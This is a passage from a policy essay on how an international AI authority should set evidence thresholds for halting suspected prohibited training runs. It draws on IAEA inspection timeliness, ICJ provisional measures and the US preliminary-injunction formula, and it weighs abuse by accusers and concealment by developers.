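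*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives deterrence qualified support, considering it especially important if there is substantive evidence that an AI catastrophe, or an adversary's decisive advantage, is imminent. The evidence must show that the threat is imminent, and imminence is not a reason to accept weaker evidence. The paper warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without halting it permanently. Developers might also make their projects so resistant to cyberattack and sabotage that only missile strikes remained, which would be "dangerously unstable". A rival with moderate suspicions would then have no mild response available, much like the authority in week 5.

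### Timeliness goals for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long planned its inspections around a deadline. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and prepared the rest of the device.

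The shorter the conversion time, the sooner the agency aims to detect a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, which stated that detection time should roughly match conversion time. That edition allowed longer detection times in states where the agency had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. So lower prior suspicion justifies less frequent checks.

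A similar scale is possible for AI chips. The draft treaty's notes estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach its limit of 10^24 operations, using lower-precision arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation. The last column applies the same rate to larger clusters:

| Nuclear material | Conversion time | H100s that would reach 10^24 operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1,200–1,700 |
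| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 560–1,700 |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 130–390 |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | 30–130 |

A run that passes the limit doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, and a run of 10^26 operations would need a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. Still, one inspection schedule wouldn't suit all sites, because a monthly visit could catch a 100-chip cluster well before it reached the limit, but a 1,600-chip cluster could reach it between visits. The draft treaty avoids this problem at declared sites by requiring continuous monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

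A state that has no suitable data centre would also have to build one, which would give other governments more warning. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

The nuclear goals determine how often to look, but not how strong the evidence must be. More frequent checks give an authority more signals before its effective deadline, so it can wait for stronger evidence. The goals also leave little time for a response. A state that diverted material just after an inspection could have its metal components ready by the time the agency noticed, with only transport and assembly left. To allow three weeks for a response, the agency would have to detect the diversion three weeks before conversion was complete. That is impossible for plutonium metal, which takes 7 to 10 days to convert, so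 governments would have to prepare a faster response or act on signs that a diversion was coming.

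## Whether a standard of proof may depend on the clock

Halting a suspected training run and finding that its developer broke the rules are separate decisions. Only the halt has a deadline, because it achieves nothing once the run has finished. A finding of a violation is worth about as much in week 50 as in week 5, because it determines who pays, who loses access to chips and what goes on the record. The argument for a falling threshold depends on a deadline, so it supports a lower standard for late halts but not for late findings. For a finding, the authority is in the position of Wald's observer, who can keep collecting evidence and uses the same threshold every week.

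Suppose that wrongly declaring a violation does nine times as much damage as failing to declare a real one. The static threshold for a finding is then 90 percent. In week 5 of the original example, an authority that started with a probability of 10 percent should halt the run after three positive signals and two negative ones, which raise the probability to 20.6 percent. Even five positive signals would raise it only to 88.5 percent, which is not enough for a finding.

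Lawyers call this kind of halt an interim measure because it leaves the outcome undecided until the facts are known. While the chips are idle, any training run there can't finish, so inspectors have time to search the site. The authority can then wait for strong evidence before it makes a finding.

A finding can have its own deadline if evidence may disappear, for example because the developer may delete its logs. The authority still does not need to accept weaker proof of guilt, because it can order the developer to keep the logs, which does almost no harm to an innocent developer.

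### Two standards at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states, often over many years, and can order provisional measures in the meantime. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* lists five conditions for such an order. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights the applicant claims must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to those rights. There must also be a risk of irreparable harm, and the matter must be urgent, meaning that the harm could well happen before the final decision. In an opinion published by the ICJ (2024), one judge describes the conditions as cumulative, so a strong showing on one can't make up for failing another.

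The Court applied them in May 2025 in *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)*, a dispute over a region that makes up more than two-thirds of Guyana. In December 2023 it had ordered Venezuela not to change the situation there while the case continued. Venezuela's president then signed six decrees aimed at taking control of the region, and its parliament passed a law making it a Venezuelan state. In February 2025 Venezuela's electoral council announced that the new state would elect a governor on 25 May. Guyana went back to the Court on 6 March, and the Court ruled on 1 May, 24 days before the vote.

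The judges kept to their earlier view that Guyana's claim to the region was plausible, without deciding who owns it, and found that the planned elections made the matter urgent. By twelve votes to three, they ordered Venezuela not to hold or prepare for elections there until the final decision. According to the ICJ's summary, the three dissenters agreed with the content of the measure but thought the 2023 order already covered it. The new order was binding and "without prejudice" to any finding on whether Venezuela had disobeyed the 2023 order.

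Even a strong case does not justify provisional measures if the matter can wait. In 2009, the International Court of Justice refused Belgium's request for such measures against Senegal because it saw neither urgency nor a risk of irreparable harm (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Belgium won on the merits in 2012.

In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the Court applied both standards to the same accusation, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. The Gambia filed the case in November 2019 and got an interim order 73 days later, but the final judgment came in November 2026, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). At the interim stage, Myanmar argued that such a grave charge required the Court to determine whether there was genocidal intent. The Court rejected this argument, as T.wai's *Preventing the Rohingya genocide in Rakhine*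 explains, and accepted that the rights The Gambia asserted were plausible.

The final judgment, which the Court reached by nine votes to six, required much more. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) describes its standards, which include lower ones for a state's duties to investigate and prevent genocide:

| Question | What the Court requires |
|---|---|
| Should it order provisional measures? | Plausible rights, urgency and a risk of irreparable harm |
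| Did a state have to investigate? | Reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act |
| Did a state have to try to prevent genocide? | A serious risk that the state knew of or should have known of |
| Did a state commit genocide? | "Fully conclusive" evidence, with intent to destroy the group as the only reasonable inference |

The duty to prevent genocide comes closest to the reasoning about deadlines, since a state must act before a genocide is complete. But the duty lowers what must be proved from a genocide to the risk of one, and the Court can still require firm proof that the risk existed.

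The international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the certainty required for a finding depends on how serious the allegation is. A graver charge calls for more certainty because a wrongful finding would do more damage. This is consistent with the static threshold falling as the suspected harm grows, because a greater danger makes it worse to do nothing.

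So the law separates interim measures from findings, and it requires less evidence when a measure can't wait. It doesn't go as far as the earlier tables, where the threshold falls as the deadline approaches. Nothing in the Guyana order suggests that a claim can be less plausible 24 days before an election than 100 days before it. Urgency is more like a condition that must be met before the Court will order interim measures at all.

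### A formula for preliminary injunctions

American courts have a closer match for the algebra. A preliminary injunction is an order that binds a party until trial. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that a judge deciding whether to grant one should minimise the expected loss that the final judgment can't repair. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in 1986, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. The judge should grant the injunction if

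P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants the order. Solving for P gives

P > Hd/(Hd + Hp)

With F in place of Hd and M in place of Hp, this is the static threshold.

The threshold depends on how much of the harm is irreparable. If a later judgment could undo half the damage from a finished run, only 2 of the 4 units would count, and the threshold would rise from 20 to 33.3 percent. This is another reason the deadline matters less in a dispute about money than in one about a dangerous model, since paying damages cannot reverse the training.

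The trial date affects the formula indirectly, through Hp, which covers only harm that would happen before the trial. Suppose a full inquiry into the suspected run would take ten weeks and settle the matter. If the weekly hazard is 4.1 percent, a real run has a 34 percent chance of finishing before the inquiry does, so Hp is 1.37 and the threshold is 42 percent. If the hazard is 9.4 percent, the chance rises to 63 percent and the threshold falls to 28 percent.

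Both figures are well below the 70 and 54 percent calculated earlier for a continuous stream of evidence at the same hazards, because the formula leaves out the option of reconsidering every week.

Courts don't fully follow the formula. Under it, a plaintiff with barely more than a 1 percent chance of winning would get an injunction if Hp were 99 times Hd. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far a large harm can make up for a weaker case. Emergency arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce, who rule on commercial disputes that can't wait for a full tribunal, have more freedom. They generally weigh urgency, the severity of the harm, the strength of the claim and the balance of interests without a strict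 checklist, according to Aceris Law's *When Can An ICC Emergency Arbitrator Grant Relief Under The 2026 Rules?* (2026).

A minimum standard makes sense if the people claiming enormous harm might be wrong. An advocate who believes that a finished run could end civilisation can push the static threshold close to zero, and nothing in the formula prevents this. The ICJ's plausibility condition offers some protection, although *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) criticises its content and scope as obscure.

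### Same evidence, different treatment

The simplest objection to a falling threshold is that guilt doesn't depend on the date. It seems unfair to treat a developer who was probably innocent on Monday as a suspect on Friday just because time is short.

The authority can agree with all of this. Halting a run in week 5 on evidence that was too weak in week 1 implies only that there is no time left to learn more, not that the authority has changed its mind about the developer.

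This reply does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the evidence against two data centres is equally strong, but the authority expects one suspected run to finish next week and the other in five weeks. It halts work at the first site and keeps watching the second. If neither site has a prohibited run, the first site's owner has lost money because of a deadline the authority wrongly assumed. Compensation would cover some of that loss, and the authority would at least owe the owner an explanation.

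People may also mistake a halt for a verdict. *Genocide Without Intent?* observes that the ICJ's interim orders against Myanmar and Israel seemed to suggest that the genocide claims themselves were plausible. People who see only the headline may not learn that an order is "without prejudice". If a mistaken halt did as much harm as a mistaken verdict, say 9 units instead of 1, the static threshold for halting would be 69.2 percent. The case for acting on weak evidence therefore depends partly on the public understanding that a halt isn't a finding, and no authority can guarantee that.

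### Claims that a run is nearly finished

An obvious tactic for an accuser who wants a rival's data centre shut down is to say that the training run is about to finish. Venezuela complained of broadly this kind of tactic when it said that Guyana's request was an abuse of process meant to "instrumentalize the Court".

The tactic can work even if the authority mostly disbelieves the accuser. Suppose it is week 1 of the original example, with free monitoring, and the authority expects any run to finish just after week 5. An accuser then says that the run will finish within the coming week. The threshold for acting at once depends on how much credit the authority gives the claim:

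| Chance that the accuser is right about the date | Threshold in week 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.1% |
| 5% | 55.7% |
| 10% | 48.2% |
| 25% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 25.4% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

A claim with a one-in-twenty chance of being right removes nearly half of the gap between 88.1 percent and the floor.

An authority that puts the probability of a run at 36.8 percent should act if it thinks the claimed deadline has more than about a 21 percent chance of being real. If the deadline is false, acting has an expected loss of 0.63, compared with 0.34 for waiting. The floor limits this damage, because a false deadline can never justify a halt when the probability of a run is below 20 percent. To get a halt below that level, an accuser would have to invent evidence of the run itself or exaggerate the harm.

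The best protection is an estimate of the finish date that doesn't come from the accuser. Venezuela's own electoral council had announced the date of the election, so Guyana didn't have to persuade the judges that one was coming. For a data centre, the authority would have to rely on power records and chip deliveries. These usually give fairly flat hazards, so an accuser who says the run will finish next week should have to produce something more specific, such as a copy of the training schedule.

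This protection is weakest when one informant supplies the evidence for both the run and its date. The authority then can't check the date without checking the informant, and it may not have time to do either.

An accuser can also create real urgency by withholding evidence until the last moment. In 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, one day before Arizona was due to execute him. Germany said it had learned important facts only days earlier. The Court granted the request the next day without a hearing, but Arizona executed LaGrand anyway. In its order, the Court noted that states should make such requests in good time.

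An AI authority could require accusers to state when they obtained each piece of evidence, and could stop listening to those who repeatedly held evidence back. But it shouldn't ignore sound evidence that arrives late, because if the run is real, doing so would mainly hurt people who had no part in the delay.

### Suspects who know the rule

A developer who knows how the threshold changes can choose which weeks to hide. In the earlier example, with hazards of 5 to 35 percent and a 10 percent starting probability, the authority stops 48 percent of real runs. Suppose the developer can disguise one week's activity, so that that week's signal is no more likely to be positive than at an innocent site, and the authority doesn't suspect this. Disguising any one of the first three signals cuts the share of runs stopped to 33 percent. Disguising the fourth cuts it to 36 percent, and disguising the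 fifth changes nothing, because an authority that hasn't acted by week 4 won't act in week 5 whatever the last signal is.

The developer therefore gains most by hiding evidence early and letting it appear when it is too late to matter. If the finish date were certain, hiding evidence would be equally useful in every week, because only the total number of positives would count. The share of runs stopped would fall from 84 to 73 percent.

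The authority can make this harder by publishing its rule but not its estimate of the finish date or the times of its measurements. It can also act without warning. According to Aceris Law, the International Chamber of Commerce's rules have allowed preliminary orders without notice to the other side since June 2026. But the developer will always know its own schedule better than the authority, and keeping the estimate secret makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the authority is inventing a deadline.

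Some suspects will refuse access. Myanmar kept investigators out, and Akin reports that the Court responded with "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar controlled the information. The Court didn't formally lower the standard of proof or make Myanmar prove its innocence. An AI authority could likewise treat a refusal as one more piece of evidence.

### Pressure on the people who set the threshold

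If officials set a new threshold for each case, powerful governments will try to influence it. Nobody can measure F or M precisely, so both are easy to dispute. An official who wants to halt a run at 10 percent needs only to claim that a finished run would do 9 units of damage instead of 4.

A court can change how it applies a standard without changing the wording, and the ICJ has faced related criticism even with a fixed list of conditions. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* argues that the Court has applied those conditions inconsistently and that states use the Court as a political stage. Akin reports that in the Myanmar case, the six judges who dissented on genocide thought the majority had diluted the established standard for proving intent.

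An authority could reduce the pressure by publishing its rule before any case arises, much as a medical trial that uses error spending commits to its schedule before the first look. A simple rule would be to order no halt until the hazard for the coming week reaches 20 percent, and after that to use the static threshold for the live-run probability. With the hazards of 5 to 35 percent, the authority would order no halt before week 3 and would use a constant threshold of 20 percent from then on.

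For an authority that starts at 10 percent, this crude rule produces the same decisions as the best policy. For one that starts at 20 percent, it raises the expected loss only from 0.43 to 0.46, because the authority sometimes waits a week too long after two early positives. Officials would have to defend only one threshold and one test of urgency.

The rule would fail with the flatter hazards that real evidence usually gives. If the hazard never rose above 9.4 percent, the authority would never order a halt, even with proof. The ICJ's idea of urgency avoids this problem because it depends on whether the harm could happen before the final decision, not next week.

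Publication also helps after a halt. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) describes an amendment that allows the Court to release states' reports on their compliance with its interim orders. Publishing similar reports for AI would let outsiders check whether a halted site was idle and whether the authority lifted the halt when it said it would. Publication wouldn't stop a determined government from pressing for an exception, and any workable rule would need some exceptions.

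### When a halt stops being interim

ICJ measures tend to do little harm to a state that has done nothing wrong. If Venezuela turned out to own the disputed region, the order would have delayed an election in a place it doesn't administer. If Myanmar was innocent, the order to refrain from genocide and preserve evidence would have done it almost no harm. So F is small in these cases, and a low standard of evidence is easy to accept. F is larger for a halted data centre, which loses money every day.

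Suppose a halt does 0.25 units of damage per week at an innocent site, which matches the 0.5 units for a two-week halt in the invented table of responses. If a halt of any length averts 3.2 units of damage from a real run, the static threshold is 13.5 percent for a two-week halt, 38.5 percent for eight weeks and 67 percent for half a year. The authority therefore needs almost as much confidence for a half-year halt as it would for an attack.

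Automatic expiry is meant to keep a halt short, and it should work well for a site that lets inspectors in. Suppose the authority halts a site at a probability of 20 percent and inspectors search it, with the 10 percent error rates assumed earlier. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 2.7 percent and the halt should end. If they find something, it rises to 69.2 percent, which is enough to extend the halt while they investigate further.

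Renewals are the weak point because each two-week extension seems as small a burden as the first halt, but without new evidence it only postpones the same decision. A dozen extensions add up to the half-year halt, which the authority couldn't have justified at 20 percent. The authority should therefore have to show, before each renewal, what it expects to learn in the next two weeks. Otherwise, interim orders can last for years, as did the 2020 order against Myanmar, which was in force for almost seven.

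Compensation for mistaken halts gives the authority a reason to take F seriously. An authority that bore only a fifth of the damage it did to innocent sites would act at 4.8 percent instead of 20. Making it pay for the whole loss would correct this. American courts often require plaintiffs to post a bond for the same purpose, and an accusing government could do the same. But compensation is less useful to a developer that has permanently lost its customers. It also transfers the loss from the developer to the authority without reducing it, so the authority shouldn't lower its threshold just because it can afford to pay.

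A cap on false accusations is harder to design. Honest accusers who act at exactly a 20 percent threshold will be wrong about four times in five. If accusers lost their standing after three mistakes, about half of them would lose it after their first three accusations, and the rule would discourage the reports the authority needs.

Penalising exaggeration would be fairer. Accusers could state a probability, and the authority could compare their statements with the results over time. If an accuser gave a probability of 40 percent for each of 20 unrelated sites and inspectors found runs at only two, a well-calibrated accuser would have less than a 0.4 percent chance of a record that bad, assuming the inspections were reliable. An accuser with a single case, however, has no record to check.

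A cap on the number of inquiries per site can also protect suspects. In the original example, an innocent site has a 16 percent chance of a mistaken intervention in each five-week inquiry. If accusers could restart the clock ten times a year by alleging a new run, with each inquiry starting again at 10 percent, the chance of at least one mistaken intervention would be 83 percent. A cap would prevent this, though a real violator could wait until the site reached its limit and then start training.

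These safeguards don't help much if the measure can't be undone. If the authority wipes the only copy of a model, or a small company goes bankrupt during the halt, lifting the order later won't bring back the model or the company. The order may still be justified, but whatever it is called, the authority should count the permanent loss in F from the start and set its threshold accordingly.
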